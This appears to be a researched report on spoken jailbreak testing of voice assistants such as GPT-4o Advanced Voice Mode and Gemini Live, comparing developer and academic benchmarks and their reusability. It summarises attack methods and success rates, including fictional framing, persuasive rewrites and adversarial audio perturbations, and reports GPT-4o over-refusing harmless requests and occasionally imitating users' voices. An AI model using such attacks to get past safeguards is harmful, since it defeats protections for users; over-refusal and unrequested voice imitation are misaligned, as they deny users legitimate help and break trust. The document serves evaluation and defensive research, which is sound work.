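# Public jailbreak tests for voice assistants since GPT-4o Advanced Voice Mode and Gemini Live

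## What is a real-time voice assistant, and what does a spoken jailbreak test measure?

A real-time voice assistant is a program that holds a spoken conversation with its user and answers about as quickly as a person would. OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, part of ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini Live both reached their first users in the summer of 2024. Both use a large language model to write or speak their replies. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer anyway. Spoken jailbreak tests measure how reliably the models refuse such requests when they arrive as audio.

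OpenAI ran its own spoken safety tests before launch. Whether anyone outside the company could have run a comparable test then, or could now, depends partly on what the model receives when somebody speaks and partly on what counts as a reusable test.

### Transcript or sound

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first voice feature on September 25, 2023, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). It was a pipeline voice assistant, in which one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT‑3.5 or GPT‑4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT‑3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT‑4. GPT‑4 received only text, so it had no access to the speaker's tone, the number of people talking or noise in the room.

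GPT‑4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network and responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average. A model that takes sound as input directly, rather than only as a transcript, is called an audio language model. If it also produces its spoken reply itself, as GPT‑4o does, it is called a speech-to-speech model.

In a pipeline, the language model refuses or answers text, so an ordinary text safety test covers most of what can go wrong, apart from transcription errors. A speech-to-speech model can receive the same words whispered, shouted, in a strong accent or over traffic, and nothing guarantees that a refusal learned from typed examples holds for all of those. Developers can still transcribe the conversation and run a text filter beside the model, as OpenAI does with GPT‑4o, but like a pipeline, the filter can miss anything the transcript gets wrong or leaves out.

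Diagrams of the two designs make the difference between them look clearer than it is in practice. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) took three open audio language models, paired a speech recognizer with the text model inside each one, and compared each pipeline's answers with the audio model's, one by one. Ultravox was close to interchangeable with its pipeline. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its pipeline. The three open models scored between 30% and 44% on recognizing emotion in television dialogue, where access to the sound ought to help, while a pipeline with a different text model scored 52%. Noise also hurt the audio models. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points on a sentiment task, while the pipeline lost 2.6.

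*WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), a general test of speech models, reports a similar result. Its pipeline did about as well overall as two of the end-to-end models, and fell clearly behind only on questions that depend on stress and tone. Neither study measured refusals, but both give reason to doubt that every audio language model makes much use of what it receives. Some may refuse or comply much as their text model would.

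Advanced Voice Mode took turns with the user and treated silence as the end of the user's turn. GPT‑Live, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default voice system in 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns, so a server has to cut the continuous stream back into messages. Testers face a similar problem. A test made of one recorded question and one reply suits a turn-based model, but a full-duplex model may start talking halfway through the question. GPT‑Live also passes harder questions to a second model (GPT‑5.5 at launch), so a score for the product can reflect the behavior of both models.

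### Launch dates

OpenAI announced GPT‑4o on May 13, 2024, but released only text and image input that day and said the new voice mode would follow. On July 30 it began a limited alpha for a small number of paying subscribers, according to its post on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024) reproduces. The feature was still in alpha on September 14, when OpenAI logged a fault titled *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024). On September 24, OpenAI began releasing it to all Plus and Team subscribers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* quotes the company's post and adds that the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other countries had to wait. The July 30 and September 24 dates rest on these posts because OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) have no entry for either step.

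*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested ChatGPT's voice mode through the phone app in May 2024 and described it as GPT‑4o's end-to-end voice mode. But OpenAI did not begin releasing speech input for GPT‑4o to the public until July. The app was almost certainly still running the pipeline, with GPT‑4o doing the text step, so the study probably measured whether GPT‑4o refused transcribed text.

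On October 1, 2024, OpenAI opened a public beta of its Realtime API, which let outside developers write programs that stream speech to the same version of GPT‑4o that Advanced Voice Mode used (*Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024). Outside testers without special access had previously needed to play recordings to a phone, as Shen and Wu's team did, but could now use a script to send them in bulk.

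Google launched Gemini Live on August 13, 2024, in English, for paying Gemini Advanced subscribers on Android phones. *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant* (Hsiao, 2024), which announced the launch, does not specify whether the model received audio or a transcript. Android Authority reported that Google did not move all Gemini Live users to an updated model with what it calls native audio until late 2025, after a limited rollout that October. This evidence is not enough to describe the 2024 version as speech-to-speech.

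OpenAI released GPT‑Live in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026) and opened it to developers on September 10 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). An updated GPT‑Live‑1.1 followed on October 15. Willison (2026) notes that ChatGPT's voice mode still used a model from the GPT‑4o era until July. Independent results on GPT‑4o's audio therefore apply to roughly the generation of model that people talked to for almost two years, and much less to the current product.

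### One request through a test

Suppose that a developer's policy forbade pancake recipes. A tester wants to know whether the assistant keeps to the policy when somebody asks aloud.

The tester starts with a written question, usually from an existing list sorted by type of harm, and turns it into a recording with text-to-speech software. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), which introduced the AJailBench test set, used 118 synthetic voices in four English accents so that the result would not depend on a single voice. Some testers then edit the recordings. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) applies 20 kinds of edit to each of 4,700 recordings, which makes 94,000 more files from the same questions.

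The recording goes to the model, which replies in speech or text. If the reply is speech, the tester normally works from a transcript. OpenAI did this with GPT‑4o, scoring only the words except when it was testing the sound itself. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, then decides whether the reply contains a pancake recipe. The tester repeats this process for every question and counts the successful jailbreaks. In Shen and Wu's study, two of the researchers labeled every reply by hand, which is one reason the study used only 30 questions.

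Each step of the test can fail through no fault of the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's testing and limits, warns that an apparent mistake may come from speech software misreading the text, particularly equations or code. Synthetic speech may also differ from real users' speech in intonation, background noise and overlapping voices. In AJailBench, some machine-written jailbreak texts contain garbled words that the software spells out letter by letter. If the model then doesn't give a harmful answer, it may not have understood the question, and a careless judge would count that as safe behavior.

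### What the scores mean

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Refusal rate is the share that the model declines. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and testers measure it on a separate set of them. Take an invented test with 100 forbidden requests and 50 harmless ones:

| Reply | Forbidden requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
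| Refusal | 80 | 4 |
| Full answer | 12 | 45 |
| Partial answer | 5 | 1 |
| Off the point | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The refusal rate on forbidden requests is 80%, and the over-refusal rate is 8% (4 out of 50). The attack success rate is 12% if only full answers count and 17% if partial answers count too. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate, because three replies were neither refusals nor answers.

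The two kinds of set should be used together, because a model that declined every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. A test also needs to define what counts as a refusal. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tells its judge not to count a reply that asks a reasonable clarifying question or answers with caveats, but to count one that declines to write a short story because a character takes heroin.

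Judges disagree about partial answers. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models across text, sound and other kinds of input, reports both a "hard" rate, which counts only full answers, and a "soft" rate, which also counts partial ones. For direct typed requests, the averages were 3.1% and 4.4%. Two people who labeled the same 50 replies had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, agreement between the language-model judge and human labels was 0.858 on whether a reply was unsafe and 0.813 on whether it was a refusal. The difference may be largely because a yes-or-no label is easier to agree on than a grade of compliance.

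Allowing repeated attempts can also raise the measured success rate. In one of its categories, *JALMBench* (2025) counts an attack as successful if any of three attempts works. In the invented test, if every request had an independent 12% chance of a full answer on each attempt, the three-attempt rate would be 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. If the same 12 requests succeeded every time and the others never did, the rate would stay at 12%. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, so a three-attempt rate isn't directly comparable with a one-attempt rate.

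Some tests measure "attack success" using plain harmful requests read aloud, with no jailbreak added. Others wrap the requests in jailbreaks, and a model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. AJailBench's questions are hard because it kept only jailbreak texts that had already worked on ChatGPT. A success rate of 12%, for example, applies to one set of questions under one scoring rule and doesn't estimate how often harmful requests succeed in everyday use.

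### What makes a test public and reusable

A test set is public and reusable only if an outsider can run it on a different model and get a comparable number. The outsider needs the questions and either the audio files or instructions exact enough to remake them, including the speech software, the voice and any editing. They also need the scoring rule, including how it treats partial answers and repeated attempts and, if a language model is the judge, which model it is and what instructions it receives. Finally, they need permission to use the test set, normally through a license. A test set that anyone can download does not qualify if nobody may lawfully run it on a commercial model.

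Tests can partly meet these conditions. If only the written questions are public, an outsider could record new audio and run a similar test, but could not tell whether a different score came from the model or the new voices.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave in whatever way they can find, and they change tactics as they learn. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers on GPT‑4o. Red teaming can find failures that no fixed list of questions would cover, but because the questions keep changing, it doesn't produce a failure rate that others can reproduce. OpenAI later turned some of its red teamers' findings into scored tests.

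OpenAI compared GPT‑4o's safety behavior across voices on an internal set of conversations, and published the scores but not the conversations. Readers can see the results, and can follow the trend if OpenAI runs the same set on a later model, but they cannot inspect the questions for gaps or run them on Gemini Live. OpenAI also reports some results as the share of replies that are "not unsafe". A score of 0.95 on that measure corresponds to an attack success rate of 5% if both measures judge replies the same way, which outsiders cannot check without the questions and the judge.

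## What did developers test before the voice launches, and what did they publish?

OpenAI published the GPT‑4o system card on August 8, 2024, nine days after the first subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode and almost seven weeks before the wider release. Google launched Gemini Live on August 13, and its announcement contains no safety results. OpenAI's card describes the company's tests in some detail and shows where an outsider would get stuck trying to repeat them.

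Only part of the GPT‑4o system card concerns voice. OpenAI used text for most of its tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models, independently assessed GPT‑4o after its text release. They examined whether the model could act autonomously or scheme against its overseers, not whether it refused spoken requests.

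### Red teaming, March to June 2024

The outside red teamers spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked from early March to late June, in four phases that OpenAI describes as follows:

| Phase | Red teamers | What the model took in | Conversations | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Audio and text | One turn | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images and text | One or several turns | Internal tool |
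| 3 | 65 | Audio, images and text | Several turns | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Audio and video | Several turns, in real time | Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app |

These numbers add up to 170, but OpenAI gives the total as "more than 100", so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

The model changed during testing. The first group tested early versions still in development, the second tested versions with some safety measures, and the last tested final candidates for release. A failure found in March may therefore have little bearing on the version customers got in July. Only the fourth phase had testers talk to the app in real time, roughly as a customer would. OpenAI does not date the phases separately, so the length of the fourth is unknown.

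OpenAI asked the red teamers to concentrate on risks from audio input and output. They tried to get the model to produce forbidden content, such as erotic, violent or self-harm material. They also looked at misinformation, impersonation and fraud, and at attempts to make the model identify a speaker or guess personal traits. OpenAI turned some of their findings into scored tests and used some to guide the creation of synthetic training data. It also reran some of their material with other voices to see whether a safeguard still held. Their multilingual examples showed that the software that checks whether GPT‑4o is speaking in an approved voice performed unevenly across languages.

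The card lists the kinds of failure red teamers looked for and, in a few cases, reports that they found one. It does not give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, so readers cannot tell how hard any of these failures was to produce.

### Text tests read aloud

For its scored tests of harmful requests, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to speech with Voice Engine, its own text-to-speech system, and played the audio to GPT‑4o. It then transcribed the spoken answers and ran the transcripts through the same rule-based classifier it used for typed conversations.

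Reusing text questions as audio takes little work, and it helps comparison because the questions and the judge stay the same. If Voice Engine reads a question correctly, a difference between the text and audio scores should come from the change to speech. The test can show whether a refusal learned in text carries over to a spoken version of the same request. But the questions were all written to be typed, so they can't include a request that is harmful only because of how it sounds. OpenAI also doesn't report how many questions there were or whether any contained a jailbreak, so they may all have been plain harmful requests.

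OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred well from text to audio. The numbers behind this conclusion differ between versions of the card. Each score below is the share of replies that passed:

| Measure | Where it appears | Text | Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not unsafe | Main table of the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not unsafe | Web version, and appendix of the PDF | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| No over-refusal | Main table of the PDF | 0.81 | 0.82 |
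| No over-refusal | Web version, and appendix of the PDF | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Audio is slightly less safe than text in the PDF's main table and slightly safer in OpenAI's web version. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and the copy it posted to a preprint server in October 2024 still has the lower scores in its main table. The text scores changed too, so a fault in the speech conversion cannot be the whole reason. One guess is that the tables come from different sets of questions or different versions of the model.

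Both tables support the claim that most refusals carried over, but not a claim that speech made GPT‑4o slightly more or less safe. Even if the 0.95 and 0.93 are right, whether the two-point gap could be chance depends on the number of questions, which is missing. With 500 questions in each mode, and treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions in each mode, the standard error would be about half a point, and the gap would be unlikely to be chance.

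GPT‑4o scored worse on over-refusal. It refused nearly one in five harmless requests in either mode by the lower scores, and about one in ten by the higher ones.

The appendix also breaks the safety score down by six serious kinds of harm. In audio, GPT‑4o scored 0.98 on sexual content involving minors and 0.99 on illegal sexual content. It scored 1.0 on the other four: extremist propaganda, violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing and instructions for self-harm. GPT‑4o handled the questions in those four categories safely, but they were too easy to distinguish it from a safer model or to show how it would respond to someone trying harder to get a harmful answer.

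The card also does not specify whether OpenAI ran the test with the product's text filter on. If it did, the scores describe the model and filter together, and an outsider who tested the same model without the filter could get a worse result.

### Tests of the voice itself

OpenAI built separate tests for some of its rules that have no typed equivalent. GPT‑4o should refuse to identify anyone, including celebrities, from their voice. But if somebody reads out a famous line and asks whose it is, the model should name the original speaker. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Accuracy on requests it should have answered rose from 70% to 83%.

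OpenAI also tested how the model responds when asked to guess things about a speaker. The model should refuse to judge someone's intelligence from a recording, since sound alone cannot show it, but may answer cautiously about an accent. Accuracy across both kinds of question rose from 60% to 84%.

During testing, GPT‑4o rarely but sometimes began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages, which users tend to produce when they cough or talk in a noisy place such as a car. It added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice and ends the conversation if they don't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

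OpenAI also studied persuasion, with more than 3,800 participants in the United States. Audio clips voiced by GPT‑4o shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips voiced by humans, and live conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice mode low risk for persuasion.

OpenAI tested whether GPT‑4o's safety depends on who is speaking, which was the test closest to the concerns of later public benchmarks. It used Voice Engine to produce the same user inputs in three of its own product voices and in 27 voices sampled from English speakers of different countries and genders. On an internal set of conversations, it found no difference between the two groups in when GPT‑4o complied or refused. On four general tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did marginally, but not significantly, worse with the 27 voices.

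This is evidence against the worry that a foreign accent alone would get around a refusal. However, the test covered only English, although the red teamers spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI notes that future evaluations should include other languages with varying accents. It reports the safety results as averages in a bar chart, which could hide poor results for a single voice.

### Noise, echoes and interruptions

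OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in testing with synthetic speech. The text-to-speech software may misread a question or sound unlike real users. Transcripts of the answers also leave out sound effects, background noise and changes of voice, so a judge who reads only the transcript can pass a reply with unacceptable audio. OpenAI used additional classifiers, such as the voice check, for some of these problems. Its filter against erotic and violent speech works from a transcript of the user's request, and OpenAI did not design it to handle nonverbal sounds.

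It handled the misreading problem mostly by leaving out tasks that are awkward to read aloud, or by rewriting them first. The reason given, that people were unlikely to dictate equations to a voice assistant, is sensible for a product test.

The most important warning comes near the end of the safety results, where OpenAI reports in two sentences that it saw "anecdotal evidence" of GPT‑4o becoming less safe when the input was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes. It saw similar decreases in safety when somebody interrupted the model while it was speaking, intentionally or not. OpenAI lists this among the problems for which safeguards were "nascent or still in development".

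OpenAI gives no rate for any of these effects, and the word "anecdotal" suggests that it had none. The effects may have been rare or mild. But noise and interruptions are common when people use a phone app, and the scored test of harmful requests was poorly suited to finding their effects, because OpenAI played synthetic recordings to the model and read the answers. The high scores and the warning can therefore both be right. The obvious next experiment is missing, which would be to run the same questions again with added noise and interruptions and report how far the score fell.

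### What an outsider could get from the card

OpenAI published the following about its audio tests:

- the phases of red teaming and the topics covered
- the general method for turning text into speech and scoring the reply
- the names of the six serious harm categories
- average scores, with the discrepancy described above

The GPT-4o system card did not include the questions, the converted audio files, the classifier's rules or the red teaming recordings, apart from a few samples. OpenAI's web version has four audio clips. Two are test questions converted to audio, both academic rather than harmful. The third is the voice imitation incident, and the fourth is a red teamer's successful jailbreak of an early version, on the subject of personal traits. The clips let a reader hear examples of what the testers encountered, but they are of no use for measuring another model.

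The card does link to three test sets that anyone can download. OpenAI prepared them with outside researchers, and they contain written questions in African languages on general knowledge and reading comprehension. OpenAI does not say why it released these harmless questions but not the safety ones. Two possible reasons are that lists of harmful requests are more sensitive, and that public questions can end up in a later model's training data, which would spoil the test.

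The card outlines the method but meets almost none of the other conditions for a reusable test. In August 2024, a researcher could have taken somebody else's list of harmful questions, converted it to audio with other speech software and scored the transcripts. That would have been a reasonable test and needed no permission from OpenAI, but nobody could have compared its result with the 0.93.

### Google and Gemini Live

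Much less information is available about Google's testing. In the launch announcement, Hsiao presents ten new voices and hands-free conversation but doesn't specifically address harmful spoken requests. The closest she comes is a general caution that generative AI can behave unexpectedly or give inaccurate information. The technology news site VentureBeat asked Google that day how it was addressing the possible harms of a humanlike voice, such as fraud, but had received no answer by publication.

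Google had earlier described its safety testing in more general terms. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, distinguishes between tests that developers use while improving a model and "assurance" tests, which a separate group runs at major milestones. That group keeps its questions from the developers and gives them only broad findings, so that nobody can train the model specifically to pass the tests.

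The same report describes tests for harmful content with three kinds of input. For text, Google wrote adversarial prompts in 12 languages. For images, experienced content moderators chose pictures and wrote questions about them. For video, Google drew on a group of more than 1,000 employees from around the world. The report describes no such tests for audio, although these models could take audio as input. Child-safety experts did check outputs "across modalities", which may have included audio.

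Google also tested Gemini Advanced, the subscription service through which Gemini Live later reached its first users. In one exercise, 164 Google testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. At the time, the service used an earlier model and did not yet include Live.

The most likely place to find audio safety results from before the launch is the technical report on Gemini 1.5, the generation of models that Google was adding to the app that summer. A later report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), refers to it for a description of Google's External Safety Testing Program, in which independent groups test the company's models. Neither that reference nor the launch announcement, which gives no results, establishes whether the 1.5 report includes results for speech.

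Google's next statements were also general. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, which announced a new generation of models in December 2024, Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu promised to keep evaluating and training the model across audio input and output, but they gave no scores and released no test set. Google also launched a service that let developers stream live audio to its models, similar to the Realtime API that OpenAI had released two months earlier.

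The external program may have missed the models that mattered most for live voice use. According to *Gemini 2.5*, it concentrates on the most capable models, and by mid-2025 it had covered Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but none of the faster Flash models. Google had launched one of those, Gemini 2.0 Flash, together with its live audio service. Internal teams may well have tested that model. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a model card dedicated to a live voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the card mentions evaluations and red teaming.

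None of these launch-period statements reports a safety test specific to Gemini Live, though Google may still have run some. *Gemini* reports that Google ran safety-policy tests on every model version it released in its products and deliberately kept the assurance questions secret. Google therefore probably tested the model behind Gemini Live, at least in text. Whether that was enough depends on whether the 2024 product gave the model audio or only a transcript. If it gave the model audio, Google needed tests like OpenAI's, and outsiders had no published results to show whether it had run them.

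## Did any public spoken safety test exist before the launches?

Yes, but the public tests were small. By early June 2024, about eight weeks before the first subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode, two academic groups had published harmful questions for testers to play aloud to ChatGPT. Amazon researchers had made a larger and more careful set but seem not to have released the recordings. All three groups did their work before OpenAI released the speech-to-speech version of GPT‑4o, so none of them tested it.

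### Amazon's recordings

On May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI announced GPT‑4o, a team at Amazon's AWS AI Labs posted *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), a study of jailbreaks against audio language models. The team started with a public list of 390 written questions in 13 categories, such as fraud and physical harm. Not every question on such a list is clearly harmful, so the team kept only the 180 that two leading language models both refused.

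Fifteen speakers of American English read the questions aloud. The team collected each question at both 8 kHz (roughly telephone quality) and 16 kHz, so the 360 files contain only 180 different questions. Using real voices avoids a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in its own tests, their reliance on synthetic speech. Amazon used a separate set of 100 harmless requests, in synthetic speech, to measure how helpful the models were.

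Claude 2.1, a text model from Anthropic, judged the replies. The team tried out different instructions for it and kept those that agreed best with its own labels on 100 questions and answers. Each reply to a harmful question got one label for safety and another for relevance, because the models sometimes misheard a question and answered something else. The results for SpeechGPT, a publicly available audio language model that also accepts typed questions, show why the second label matters:

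| Harmful questions given as | Safe | Relevant | Safe and relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 53.3% | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| Speech | 61.3% | 73.9% | 43.9% |

The share of SpeechGPT's replies that were both safe and relevant was more than nine points lower with speech than with text. Its score for safety alone was higher with speech, but about a quarter of its replies to speech had little to do with the question. OpenAI's "not unsafe" score could also count irrelevant replies as safe.

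Amazon's own models did better. The safest gave a safe and relevant reply to 97.5% of the harmful recordings, but its better version gave a helpful reply to only 42% of the harmless requests. Another, built on a more capable text model, scored 83.9% on safety and 81% on helpfulness. Both refusals and bad answers lower the helpfulness score, so it doesn't measure over-refusal alone.

Most of the study is about attacks that add small, calculated changes to a recording. They worked about 90% of the time when the attacker had full access to the model, and about 10% of the time when the attacker had prepared them on a different model. Nobody could have run the full-access version against ChatGPT, because its internals are private.

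The team also added ordinary random noise, for comparison. OpenAI later reported "anecdotal evidence" that noise made GPT‑4o less safe, and this test is the closest the early research came to measuring that effect. With noise, SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to 20% to 22% of the recordings it had originally handled safely, while Amazon's models stayed below 8%. It is unclear how much of this the noise caused. A recording counted as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer, so some of the failures may come from the repeated attempts. For SpeechGPT, the louder noise also led to no more failures than noise a thousand times weaker.

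Peri's team withheld its training data and models because of possible misuse, but said it was considering releasing the test data with the final version of the paper. The team published that version in August 2024, but there is no clear sign that it also released the recordings. An outsider could have repeated the screening on the same public list and found new people to read the questions, but the scores would not have been directly comparable with Amazon's.

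### Questions played to a phone

The two academic groups tested ChatGPT itself, playing synthetic recordings to the mobile app by hand.

Shen and colleagues, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, posted their study on May 29. They picked five questions at random from each of six categories that OpenAI's usage policy forbade. Over ten days they held about 1,000 voice conversations, including follow-up experiments. These were the main results in English, with counts worked out from the published rates:

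| How the team asked | Attack success rate | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 23.3% | 7 of 30 |
| Known text jailbreak, read aloud | 3.3% | 5 of 150 |
| Fictional framing | 77.8% | 70 of 90 |

Adding a jailbreak made the questions less likely to work, partly because the jailbreak texts took an average of 171 seconds to read out and the app sometimes started answering at a pause, before it had received the question. The app also refused many of these texts when the team attached only a simple sum, so OpenAI may have had a filter that recognized well-known jailbreaks. The 3.3% therefore reflects the length and familiarity of the texts at least as much as the model's caution with speech.

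The 23.3% is also uncertain, because with 30 questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 41%. The questions came from the same public list that Amazon used, but without Amazon's screening, which removed more than half of the list. Some of the seven questions the model answered may be ones that other well-behaved models would also have answered.

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), a group led from Beihang University in China, got a different result for plain questions in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*. They chose 40 requests, ten in each of four categories, from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful written requests that many jailbreak studies use. They recorded each request in its original form and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 200 recordings, and judged the replies by hand.

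None of the 40 plain requests worked when spoken, and two worked when typed. Two kinds of jailbreak that add machine-generated text also failed every time in speech, which the team attributed to symbols getting lost when software reads them aloud. Two kinds of persuasive rewriting worked 80% and 85% of the time in speech, compared with 87.5% and 90% in text. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, because the spoken assistant sometimes said "Sure" and asked for details, but the test allowed only one turn.

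Shen's team used the same four category names for 20 of its plain questions and got harmful answers to five. Both teams used the same OpenAI text-to-speech software and the same app, within weeks of each other. The difference between 5 of 20 and 0 of 40 is unlikely to be chance, so it probably comes from how the questions were worded or how strictly people judged the answers. Neither result is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT's voice feature gave harmful answers in general.

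### Which version of ChatGPT they tested

The app almost certainly still ran the older pipeline when Shen's team and the Beihang researchers used it, though both groups describe their results as findings about GPT‑4o's new audio ability. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* that its new desktop app would start with the existing Voice Mode and that GPT‑4o's audio features would come later.

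Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out on May 15 that many users had mistaken the old voice mode for the new one. The mistake was easy to make because the app displayed the name GPT‑4o and had a voice button. On May 16, OpenAI updated its iPhone app to show a notice that the new mode was "coming soon".

OpenAI had planned to start the alpha in late June but delayed it by a month. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s long-awaited new Voice Mode will roll out to Plus subscribers* (2024), the company needed the time partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. Both teams had posted their studies by June, at least a month before the alpha began.

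Shen's team got 23.3% with each of three synthetic voices, but GPT‑4o received only transcripts. The result is therefore no evidence about how the speech-to-speech model responds to different speakers, although the team concluded that the voice made no difference.

The explanation for the 77.8% is also doubtful. The team designed its fictional framing around the voice mode's humanlike manner but compared spoken prompts only with other spoken prompts, so typed versions might have worked just as well. The Beihang results make this more plausible, because the persuasive rewrites worked about equally well spoken and typed, as one would expect if GPT‑4o received text either way.

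Shen's team still showed that a spoken conversation could get harmful answers out of the ChatGPT voice feature people were using in May 2024. The questions remained useful after OpenAI replaced the pipeline, because anyone with access to Advanced Voice Mode could play them again.

### What outsiders could download

Shen and colleagues released their questions in English and Chinese, along with a script that turns them into speech using a named OpenAI voice. The MIT license lets others reuse the material, including commercially. The repository lists no finished recordings, but the script specifies almost exactly how to make them. A person then has to play each file by hand.

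The scoring is harder to repeat because other people could judge answers differently from the two researchers, particularly partial answers. The team told OpenAI about its findings before publishing them, so the company knew of the study well before it released Advanced Voice Mode.

The Beihang team shared its audio on the code-sharing site GitHub, where *Jailbreak_GPT4o* (NY1024, 2024) offers a download called Audio_AdvBench. A software directory recorded the page on August 12, 2024, the day before Google launched Gemini Live, and gives June 5 as the date of its last change. The directory lists no license file, so outsiders could get the recordings but had no clear permission to reuse them. The page includes code for judging replies, though the team had judged the spoken ones by hand.

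Shen's material comes closest to a public, reusable test set. It includes the questions, a license and instructions for making the audio, and lacks only a precise scoring rule. The Beihang set has the advantage of fixed recordings, so testers can be sure they used the same audio.

### Toxic speech and written questions

Meta had published a far larger collection of speech in January 2024. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes 20,000 short clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Most of it is ordinary speech from existing collections. People labeled each clip as toxic or not, and found toxicity in about 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones. The labels cover insults, hate speech and threats, and for English and Spanish they also record whether a clip was toxic because of an aggressive tone or a raised voice. The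 team describes the data as freely available.

MuTox is for building and testing software that detects toxic speech, so the correct output is a label for what the speaker said. A jailbreak test measures how an assistant replies to a request, and harmful requests often contain nothing toxic. Under the invented ban on pancake recipes, a polite question about batter would be a forbidden request, but swearing at the assistant would not.

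A developer could still play MuTox clips to an audio language model and check whether it swears back. That would be a useful safety test, but it would not measure whether the model refuses to help with fraud. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's July report on its Llama 3 models, cites MuTox and describes early work on speech understanding that Meta had not yet released. The citation links MuTox to a developer of audio language models but does not show that MuTox tests refusals.

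The French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, a speech-to-speech model that people could run themselves. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) calls Moshi the first open-source system of its kind to hold spoken conversations in real time. The reference in *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) dates Kyutai's technical report to September 2024. Outsiders could therefore test Moshi without playing recordings to a phone or waiting for OpenAI to accept audio from developers.

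Moshi works with text and speech together, so if Kyutai used a public list of written questions to check the model's safety, the list could test some of what Moshi had learned about refusing. It could not show whether Moshi would understand the same questions when spoken, or refuse them if the speaker sounded upset or interrupted. SpeechGPT, for example, nearly always understood questions in text, but a quarter of its spoken replies to them missed the point. To test Moshi on speech, someone would first have to record the questions and decide how to score the replies.

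### How close the public tests came to OpenAI's

The table compares the material that existed by the wide release of Advanced Voice Mode on September 24, 2024:

| Material | Date | Harmful spoken requests? | Could an outsider reuse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peri and colleagues | May 2024 | 180, in human voices | Apparently not, as the recordings stayed private |
| Shen and colleagues | May 2024 | 30, plus jailbreak versions | Mostly, but the scoring depends on human judgment |
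| Ying and colleagues | June 2024 | 40, plus jailbreak versions | Partly, with recordings but no listed license |
| Costa-jussà and colleagues | January 2024 | None, only clips labeled for toxicity | Yes for detecting toxicity, not for testing refusals |
| Moshi | September 2024 | None, as it is a model | It could be the subject of a test |

The sets from Shen's and Ying's teams are the same kind of test as OpenAI's main scored audio test. They also include jailbreaks, which OpenAI's scored questions may not have. But 30 or 40 basic questions can only detect large problems. If a model gave harmful answers to 2% of such requests, a test of 40 would get no harmful answers about 45% of the time.

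Neither public set included harmless requests. Amazon's set did, but its recordings weren't available. OpenAI compared GPT‑4o's refusals across 30 synthetic voices, while Shen's team used three voices, and the Beihang study doesn't report comparing voices. Neither public set had an equivalent to OpenAI's voice identification tests or its months of red teaming.

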